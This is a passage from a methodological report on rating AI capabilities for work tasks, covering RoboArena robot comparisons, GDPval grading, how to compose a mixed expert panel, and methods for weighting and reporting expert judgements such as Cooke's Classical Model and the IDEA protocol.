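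A surprising result like this could arise because C happens to be good at the tasks in those 14 comparisons. Atreya and colleagues therefore extended the model to sort comparisons into hidden groups of tasks, estimate how hard each group is, and let each system be better or worse at a group than its overall strength suggests. The model forms the groups from the preferences alone, without task descriptions. With the default 60 groups and seven systems, it estimates 420 adjustments from 612 comparisons. The calculation would be unstable without a penalty that keeps the adjustments small.

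Atreya and colleagues checked their rankings against the average progress scores from all 4,284 trials. The extended model came closest, and every version came closer than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 trials per system. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking. But the check favours their method, because the same evaluators supplied both the preferences and the progress scores on the same tasks, while the conventional test used different tasks. A fairer check would compare both methods with trials that new evaluators run on a third set of tasks.

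### What the raters had to know

| | GDPval grader | RoboArena evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the work | Experience in the occupation | Everyday knowledge of household and office objects |
| Practical skill | Opening and reading the files | Running the arm and cameras, restoring the scene |
| Source of the task | Another professional in the occupation | The evaluator |
| Standard of success | A professional's product | The evaluator's own view of the two attempts |

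A GDPval grader can be excellent at the job without having read any research on language models. A lawyer, for example, can see that a contract is missing a clause without knowing why the model left it out. By contrast, AI researchers on the OECD's work-task panel struggled because they did not know the trades.

Robot evaluators need technical skill, though not much knowledge of the latest research. When they compare two systems, they have to reset the scene precisely, because putting a cup back five centimetres from where it was gives the second system a different task. They also have to recognise success when nobody has defined it. In one comparison, both robots were told to push a cup but picked it up, and the evaluator preferred the one that then let go and returned to its starting position. Someone who needed the cup pushed might have called both attempts failures. For a task such as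 waving hair, a roboticist could run the equipment, but a cosmetologist would have to judge the result.

The organisers, rather than the raters, need the AI expertise, because they choose the systems and set them up. When OpenAI told GPT-5 to check its files for errors and gave it a few other aids, graders preferred its work 5 percentage points more often. An organiser who does not know language models well could miss such an improvement and report too low a score. In robotics, the organisers must also choose an arm, a gripper and control systems that work together.

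Blind comparison protects against evaluators favouring their own systems, a bias that panels of researchers can't easily avoid. Karl Pertsch, one of the evaluators, was also first author of the paper that introduced the strongest of the seven control systems. He did not know which system he was running, so he could not deliberately favour his own, although someone who has worked with a system for months may recognise it by how it moves.

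### Cost, number of trials and safety

Each comparison of digital work took graders over an hour on average, so scoring one model took about 2,000 hours of professional work. Robot trials are shorter. If each of the 4,284 trials took two minutes, including resetting the scene, they would take about 143 hours in total. But every trial occupies a robot and a person in the same room, while hundreds of graders can read reports at the same time. According to *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, tests of mobile robots take especially long to build and run.

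Atreya and colleagues set up a credit system to spread the work. A laboratory that runs a comparison for others earns a credit for a comparison of its own control system. Several institutions also donate comparisons to researchers who have no robot. Claru's *RoboArena Dataset Snapshot* (2026) counts 3,883 evaluation sessions by July 2026, so the arrangement seems to attract laboratories.

A panel needs more comparisons when the systems perform similarly. If evaluators prefer one system 75% of the time, 16 comparisons put that result two standard errors from an even split. If they prefer it 55% of the time, it takes 400. One hundred comparisons among seven systems leave only about five for each pair, which is enough to separate strong systems from weak ones but not to rank close competitors.

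Bad work in GDPval harms nobody during the trial, although professionals judged that about 3% of GPT-5's losing products would have been catastrophic if used. A robot, however, can break its own arm during an evaluation. Atreya and colleagues therefore first run each new control system in a test area where a trained evaluator can intervene quickly. This screening protects the equipment, but it would not be enough for a robot that lifts a patient or holds scissors next to a customer's face, so the tasks that most worried the OECD's experts also remain the hardest to test.

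### Another robot or another room

The results from RoboArena should carry over to other rooms better than those of a single laboratory, because the evaluators varied the lighting, camera positions, tables and objects. But robotics researchers had arranged every room for an arm on a table. The 2025 study did not test whether the ranking holds for other robots, and Atreya and colleagues list this as a limitation. A control system trained on one arm may fail on another with different joints or a different hand.

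Simulation offers a partial check. NVIDIA reports that the ranking from its simulated test, RoboLab, correlates strongly with RoboArena's. Paper Notes' *RobotArena ∞* describes a 2026 test in which a program turns videos of real robots into simulated scenes and members of the public compare the results. The test ranked six systems from more than 8,500 preferences. Raters need no equipment, but they cannot notice what the simulation leaves out, such as how a real cloth slips.

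A ranking that carries over may still mislead someone who wants to know what robots can do, because the best of several weak systems still comes first. A version of π0-FAST, the method behind the strongest system in the original RoboArena study, succeeded in 23.3% of trials in one part of NVIDIA's test and in less than 10% in the other two. GDPval avoids this problem by comparing AI with a professional, and a robot test could do the same by having a person attempt each task. Without such a comparison, a ministry should look at success rates before ranks.

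The videos and comments from RoboArena show capability better than the ranking does. The seven systems were fairly good at picking up objects and putting them into containers. They did badly with tools, cloth and precise alignment, and the best one moved even when told to do nothing. These results fit the OECD's level 2 rating for manipulation.

### What trials leave to expert judgement

Most tasks will remain untested. The 220 public GDPval tasks cover 208 of the 1,470 tasks that O*NET lists for the 44 occupations, or 14%. GDPval includes no manual work and no tasks that require conversation, confidential data or specialised software. RoboArena's evaluators chose tasks that interested them, so their tasks don't represent a metalworker's or a nurse's daily work. For each untested task, an expert still has to decide which tested task is most similar and how much harder the untested one is.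 For physical work, the expert needs to understand why a robot that can fold a towel may be unable to wrap hair around a rod.

A trial is also impossible if the right machine is not available. The arm in RoboArena has a two-fingered gripper, which may partly explain its failures with tools. Only an expert in robot hands could say whether a better gripper exists and whether the same control system could use it.

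Drawing conclusions about jobs from results on tasks requires both kinds of expert. GPT-5 finished the GDPval tasks about 90 times faster than the professionals. But Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that the work goes only 1.12 times faster if a professional checks each result and redoes the task whenever the AI's product is not better than their own. Checking took 109 minutes on average, and redoing a task took almost seven hours. GPT-5 saved little time because graders preferred its work only 39% of the time, so a model at today's level would save more.

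Real requests are also less complete than the test instructions. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it had trouble working out what the client wanted. OpenAI acknowledges that testing a single attempt does not capture work that improves over several drafts. A professional in the field can estimate how often the job involves such work, and an AI researcher can estimate how well current agents handle it.

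In December 2026, OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) compared GDPval results with how businesses use OpenAI's models. Departments whose tasks had gained most from a new model tended to increase their use of its most advanced models faster. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026), the correlation across 19 departments was 0.34. That accounts for about 12% of the variation, and with so few departments it could easily be due to chance.

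## Designing a panel that covers several subfields

Most tasks will never get a trial, so a ministry that wants ratings for many kinds of work still needs a panel. To rate how well AI can write an office letter, panelists mainly need to know about language systems. To rate how well it can read a chart aloud, they also need to know about vision systems, and to rate how well it can help a patient out of bed, they need to know about robotics as well.

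### Matching people to tasks

A table of what each task requires can show which experts are missing before anyone sends an invitation.

| Task | Language | Vision | Robotics | Task specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write an office letter | Wording, tone, use of the facts | Only if the source documents are scans | None | Office manager |
| Read a chart aloud | Choosing what to mention, speaking clearly | Axes, labels, values between gridlines | None | Someone who describes charts for blind listeners |
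| Help a patient out of bed | Giving instructions, understanding answers | Posture, tubes, position of the bed | Grip, balance, force on the body | Nurse or physiotherapist |

Suppose the ministry's panel already has four language researchers. They can judge whether a model writes fluent letters, but they may not know what a company can promise a customer. Adding two office managers would give the panel that knowledge.

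For the chart, the ministry adds four vision researchers, who know how often models misread a value. At least one of the language researchers should also work on speech. Two people who describe charts for blind listeners can explain what makes a description useful. For example, a listener may want the overall trend before the figures.

A panel rating how well robots handle patients requires four roboticists, at least two of whom should work on robots that touch people. A nurse and a physiotherapist can say how much weight a patient can bear and when a helper has to stop.

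The panel now has 12 AI researchers and six task specialists. Only the researchers rate AI capabilities. The task specialists describe each task, define success and answer questions during the rating.

Four researchers per subfield is a compromise. With only one, the ministry would depend on a single opinion, and if it had two and they disagreed, it could not tell whose view was unusual. Shao and colleagues required only two raters per task, but their panel covered a single area. A panel of twelve is also about as large as it needs to be for averaging ratings. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, in *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, put the typical useful group size at 5 to 12, with diminishing returns above that.

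Few people could fill several cells of the table. Participants at a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) said that meaningful estimates require knowledge of both a domain and AI development, so a mixed panel works only if its members share what they know. Many participants also wanted to test whether language models could stand in for missing experts, though some worried that the method was new and lacked validation. Until someone has tested it on ratings of robots, a language model is a poor substitute for the roboticist in the last row of the table.

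### Sending each question to matching specialists

The ministry could ask only language researchers about the letter and only roboticists about the patient. This would save time and keep uninformed guesses out of the average.

Baret and colleagues rejected this for the OECD's test questions because many of the questions involve more than one subfield. With the chart, for example, a vision researcher may know that a model reads the bars correctly but not whether it can explain them to a listener.

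Specialists are also not always the best judges of their own area. In *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, researchers forecast whether other laboratories could reproduce published experiments. They gave reproduction at least a 75% chance in 63% of forecasts about their own area, compared with 51% of their other forecasts. Their average error score was slightly higher in their own area (0.61 against 0.52), though the difference could be due to chance. Forecasting an experiment differs from judging an existing robot, but the result is a reason to include some outsiders on every question.

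One way to answer the OECD's objection is to split the task by subfield. In the patient example, vision researchers would rate whether AI can see how the patient is lying, roboticists whether it can support and move the patient, and language researchers whether it can talk with the patient. Kalamova reports that the OECD's experts greatly appreciated such breakdowns, which gave them a clearer view of what AI could and could not do.

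The difficulty comes when someone has to put the parts back together. Suppose the specialists estimate that a robot succeeds at seeing in 90% of attempts, at talking in 90% and at moving the patient in 70%. If the failures always happen on different attempts, they add up to 10% + 10% + 30%, and the robot completes the whole task half the time. If the other failures happen only when the lift fails too, it succeeds 70% of the time. In general, for *k* parts with success rates *p*₁ to *p*ₖ, the rate for the whole lies between

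1 − [(1 − *p*₁) + … + (1 − *p*ₖ)]

The rate for all parts together lies between 100% minus the sum of each part's shortfall from 100% (or zero, if this is negative) and the lowest individual rate. The range widens as the number of parts grows. Six parts at 90% each allow anything from 40% to 90%.

Even this range is too optimistic if the list leaves something out. For example, a robot lifting a patient must stop when the patient says it hurts. A language researcher might rate whether the robot understands the words and a roboticist whether it can lift, while nobody rates whether it reacts in time. A single model that takes in a picture and produces speech may also not follow the steps the panel rated when it reads the chart.

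Splitting a task is still useful if the panel treats the ratings of its parts as evidence and then rates the whole task. Specialists in the relevant subfield rate each part first. Everyone sees the results, and then all 12 researchers rate the whole task, with "Don't know" as an option. If the chart and patient tasks each have three parts and four specialists rate each part, this adds 24 ratings to the 36 for the whole tasks. That is two-thirds more work, which is manageable for three tasks but would be a burden for a hundred.

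### How the mix of subfields moves the average

If roboticists make up a share *s* of the panel and rate a task an average of *d* points higher than the other panelists do, they raise the panel's mean by *s* × *d* points. The table uses a gap of 15 points and a panel of 12.

| Roboticists on the panel | Effect on the mean |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 points |
| 4 | 5 points |
| 6 | 7.5 points |
| 8 | 10 points |

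Absences can also shift the mean rating. If two of the four roboticists miss the survey, only two of the remaining ten raters are roboticists, and they raise the mean by 3 points instead of 5. In a yearly survey, that 2-point drop could be mistaken for a decline in AI capabilities.

The ministry can prevent this by fixing each subfield's share of the weight in advance. It calculates one mean for the roboticists and another for everyone else, then combines them in the same proportions every time. Choosing the proportions takes judgement, since roboticists arguably deserve more than a third of the weight on the patient and none on the letter. But raising their share from a third to a half changes the result by only 2.5 points in this example, so the ministry can publish both versions.

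A larger panel with the same mix would reduce the effect of chance differences between raters, but the 5 points that come from one-third of the panel being roboticists would remain.

### What a small panel can detect

The ministry may also want to know whether roboticists really do rate the task differently. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 12 points in both groups, the 95% margin of error for the gap between four roboticists and eight others is

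2.23 × 12 × √(1/4 + 1/8) ≈ 16 points.

The factor 2.23 comes from the *t* distribution, which allows for the uncertainty in estimating the spread from 12 people. An observed gap of 15 points would therefore be compatible with no real difference. If the true gap were 10 points, a panel this size would find a significant difference less than a quarter of the time.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gap, the ministry would need about

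2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 12² / 10² ≈ 23 people

in each group. The standard deviation of 12 is an assumption, and the OECD's reading and science panels were closer to 16. At 16 points, the margin for four against eight grows to about 22 points and the number needed to 41 per group. If only 11% of those invited complete the survey, as with the OECD's experienced researchers, finding even 23 roboticists would take about 210 invitations.

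The ministry can get more information from a small panel by comparing each rater's own scores across tasks. A roboticist, for example, may rate everything highly, including office letters. Subtracting each rater's average for language tasks from their average for physical tasks removes this tendency, and the ministry can then compare the differences between subfields. If these differences have a standard deviation of 8 points instead of 12, the margin falls from 16 points to 11. This works better with several tasks of each kind, because an average of several ratings varies less than a single rating.

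### Weighting by reputation or self-rated knowledge

Equal weights are the simplest way to combine ratings, but they give a novice as much influence as a leading researcher. One alternative is to ask raters how much they know about each task and give more weight to those who say they know more.

*Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026) uses eight experts' estimates of how well security measures work. It weights each estimate by the expert's rating of their own expertise and shows the result next to the equally weighted one, so that readers can see how much the weights matter.

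Research suggests that experts are poor judges of their own ability. In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) tested 123 specialists in fields such as medicine and ecology at six workshops. Before answering factual questions, participants rated how well they and the others would do. Their self-ratings closely matched their colleagues' ratings of them (correlations of 0.68 to 0.94), but the colleagues' ratings did not significantly predict accuracy in any workshop. After a discussion, the better-regarded experts were somewhat more accurate in five of the six workshops. Reputation may therefore be slightly informative, but groups of 13 to 25 are too small to establish this.

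Two other studies give little support to such weights. In *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, the combined predictions of people who called themselves extremely knowledgeable were worse than those of the whole sample. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* compared 76 people who answered questions about the Great Barrier Reef. Their age, title, employer and route into the study made no clear difference to their performance, although those with at least one publication seemed better at judging their own uncertainty.

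It might work better to ask raters a specific question, such as "Have you used or read a paper about a robot that moves patients, and which one?", because others can check the answer. If asked "How expert are you in robotics?", raters may report their status instead. The answers to the specific question are probably more useful in the discussion than as weights, because a rater who knows of such a robot can tell the others about it.

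### Cooke's classical method

Roger Cooke's Classical Model weights experts by their performance on test questions. The organisers know the answers or will soon learn them, but the experts don't. For each question, each expert gives three numbers, which the true value should have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

The three numbers divide the possible values into four ranges. Over many questions, an expert who judges uncertainty well should find 5% of the true values in the lowest range, 45% in each of the two middle ranges and 5% in the highest. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, gives the formula for comparing an expert's results with this pattern. With *N* questions, observed shares *s*ₖ and expected shares *p*ₖ, it is

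*T* = 2*N* Σ *s*ₖ ln(*s*ₖ/*p*ₖ).

The accuracy score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a *T* at least this large by chance, according to a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. A second score, for information, is higher for experts who give narrower ranges. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and organisers can set the weight to zero for anyone whose accuracy score falls below a cut-off.

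To use this for the patient, the ministry would have to ask for a number, such as how many of 100 transfers the best published robot would complete safely. Suppose three raters have answered ten test questions about other robot trials. The information scores and estimates are invented for the example.

| Rater | True values in each of the four ranges | Accuracy score | Information score | Weight | Mean estimate of successful transfers |
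|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 | 1.0 | 78% | 30 |
| B | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 1.5 | 21.5% | 60 |
| C | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.0 | 0.5% | 80 |

For rater A, *T* is 2 × 10 × ln(0.5/0.45), or about 2.1, which gives an accuracy score of 0.55. Rater C gave the narrowest ranges, but they missed the true value on six of the ten questions, so C's weight is close to zero. The mean is 57 successful transfers with equal weights and 37 with Cooke's weights.

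Job titles and subfields don't affect an expert's weight under this method, so a vision researcher who judges robot trials well would count for more than a careless roboticist. The choice of test questions is therefore crucial. Hemming and colleagues advise using test questions that require the same knowledge as the main questions, have a similar format, and are neither easy to guess nor too hard for an expert to judge. At least two people who know the subject should review them. Test questions about robots could use results that a laboratory has measured but not yet published.

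A single question can also change an expert's score considerably. In Hemming and colleagues' study of the Great Barrier Reef, the highest possible accuracy score on 13 questions was 0.93, but the best expert scored 0.53 because one more true value than expected fell outside the expert's ranges.

Related test questions provide less information about calibration than the same number of independent ones. If all ten questions come from trials of one robot arm that turns out to be unusually clumsy, everyone who expected a normal arm will look badly calibrated. In three studies on political violence, conflict and oil markets, Calleo estimates that 18 to 21 related questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones, although the estimate depends on how one models the relationship between the questions.

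### Whether performance weights help

The strongest evidence for Cooke's method comes from its supporters. In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) analysed 49 studies on subjects such as food-borne disease and melting ice sheets, with 530 experts and 580 test questions in total. About three-quarters of the experts failed the accuracy test at the 5% level. When the researchers set the weights using 80% of the questions and checked them on the rest, performance weights scored better than equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies.

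They also tested whether luck explained the experts' differences by shuffling the answers within each panel 1,000 times and comparing the shuffled panels with the original. If luck explained everything, the original panel's average accuracy should rank in the top 5% in two or three of the 49 studies. It did in 20. They expect luck could still account for the differences in about a fifth of the panels.

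Combining experts' ranges using performance weights reduced the typical error by 39% compared with simply averaging their middle estimates. Cooke and colleagues report a 65% reduction, but their calculation shows that the simple average's typical error was 1.65 times as large, which is a 39% reduction. Most of this came from asking experts for ranges and combining the full distributions, which cut the error by 32% even with equal weights. Performance weights then cut the remaining error by about 12%.

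Supporters of performance weights often cite results that use the same questions to set the weights and to judge them. By this test, Colson and Cooke found in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* that performance weights did better in all but one of 33 studies. They acknowledge that a true test on new questions is rarely possible. Hemming and colleagues found that performance weights can improve an average but concluded that nobody can guarantee this in advance. Baret and colleagues note that valid weights are difficult to obtain and that weighting may alienate the experts. A well-known researcher who receives a weight of zero may not return the next year, which is a problem in robotics because roboticists are hard to replace.

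Calleo's simulations also suggest caution about optimising performance weights, which organisers often do by choosing the cut-off that gives the combined answer the best score on the test questions. In the simulations, optimising put nearly all the weight on one or two of the eight experts and gave results about as good as equal weights. Performance weights that were not optimised reduced the error score on new questions by 13% to 19% compared with equal weights.

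Optimised weights could remove a whole subfield from a mixed panel. The test questions also have to match the task, because skill at judging language models does not qualify someone to judge a lift. Separate sets of ten for language, vision and robotics would mean 30 test questions for three tasks. That many questions would make sense for a standing panel that rates hundreds of tasks, but for this panel, equal weights within each subfield and fixed shares between subfields are easier to defend.

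### The IDEA protocol

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* uses the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate and Aggregate). Experts make private estimates, hold a discussion, receive a summary of it, and then make a second round of private estimates. Organisers can combine the final estimates using equal weights or Cooke's weights.

In the first step, each rater studies the task and makes a private estimate. Raters often give their lowest plausible value, highest plausible value and best estimate, then say how confident they are that the true value lies between the lowest and highest. Hemming and colleagues report that asking for estimates this way reduces overconfidence compared with asking directly for fixed percentiles, as Cooke's method does.

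The raters then see each other's answers and discuss them. According to *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), the discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording, encourage critical thinking and share evidence. That study used IDEA to connect benchmark results with real risks. Its organisers showed cybersecurity experts the hardest task that an imagined language model could solve and asked how likely a criminal group would be to develop malware with the model's help, then repeated the question with increasingly hard tasks. A ministry could do the same for robots by asking a nurse and a roboticist what it would mean for patient transfers if a robot could lift a 70 kg dummy, and then if it could lift one that moves.

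In the patient example, a language researcher might first answer 80 because of an impressive video. During the discussion, a roboticist explains that the video shows a healthy volunteer who stood up with little help, and the nurse adds that most patients on the ward can't do that. The language researcher can then lower the estimate without having to defend the first one in public.

Burgman and colleagues found that average accuracy improved after discussion in all six of their workshops. They had no control group that answered twice without discussion, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look at the questions. The average after discussion was about as accurate as the most highly regarded expert's first answer, or more accurate.

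The ministry should collect the new estimates before the meeting ends, since none of the OECD's experts revised theirs afterwards. This takes a few minutes for three tasks. If there are a hundred, the ministry could ask again only about the tasks that raters disagreed on or learned something new about.

### What to publish

Medical researchers have written a reporting guideline, *ACCORD (ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document)*, for biomedical studies that use expert-panel methods such as Delphi. Its checklist, which *Improving the Transparency and Replicability of Consensus Methods* reproduces, includes a description of the organisers' own roles and expertise. This would be useful for AI ratings because an organiser who knows only language models may write vague questions about robots.

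An older checklist, in *Using the Delphi Technique to Determine Which Outcomes to Measure*, begins with the size and composition of the panel. According to the same paper, agreement in the last round can look stronger than it is if members have dropped out. Of ACCORD's 72 panel members, 58 completed the first round and 51 completed the third.

A description of a panel that rates AI should include each member's subfield. *Ideation Arena* (2026), in which AI researchers judged research ideas written by language models, is a good example. Of its 105 raters, 89 listed language processing, 69 computer vision and 49 robotics. Raters could choose several areas, so at least 33 of the 49 who listed robotics also listed language. A ministry should therefore ask each member for one main subfield as well. Otherwise, a panel of language researchers with a side interest in robots could look balanced.

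The panel should also publish the results for each subfield, with the number of raters and the spread of their answers. If a subfield has only two raters, readers can work out both ratings from the mean and the spread, so raters need to know this before they agree to take part.

"Don't know" answers need their own column. The OECD left them out when it calculated its averages, which is reasonable but can hide how few people answered. If four roboticists each say 75% and the other eight raters say "Don't know", the published mean is 75%. If those eight had given percentages, the mean could have been anywhere from 25% to 92%.

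Finally, the ministry should state the assumptions it gave the raters. For the patient, an entry might specify a 70 kg adult who can stand on one leg, a hospital room with an adjustable bed, a robot already described in the literature and a nurse within reach. It might then report that four roboticists averaged 40%, five other researchers averaged 25% and three answered "Don't know". The unweighted mean of the nine ratings is 32%, and giving the roboticists one-third of the weight lowers it to 30%.
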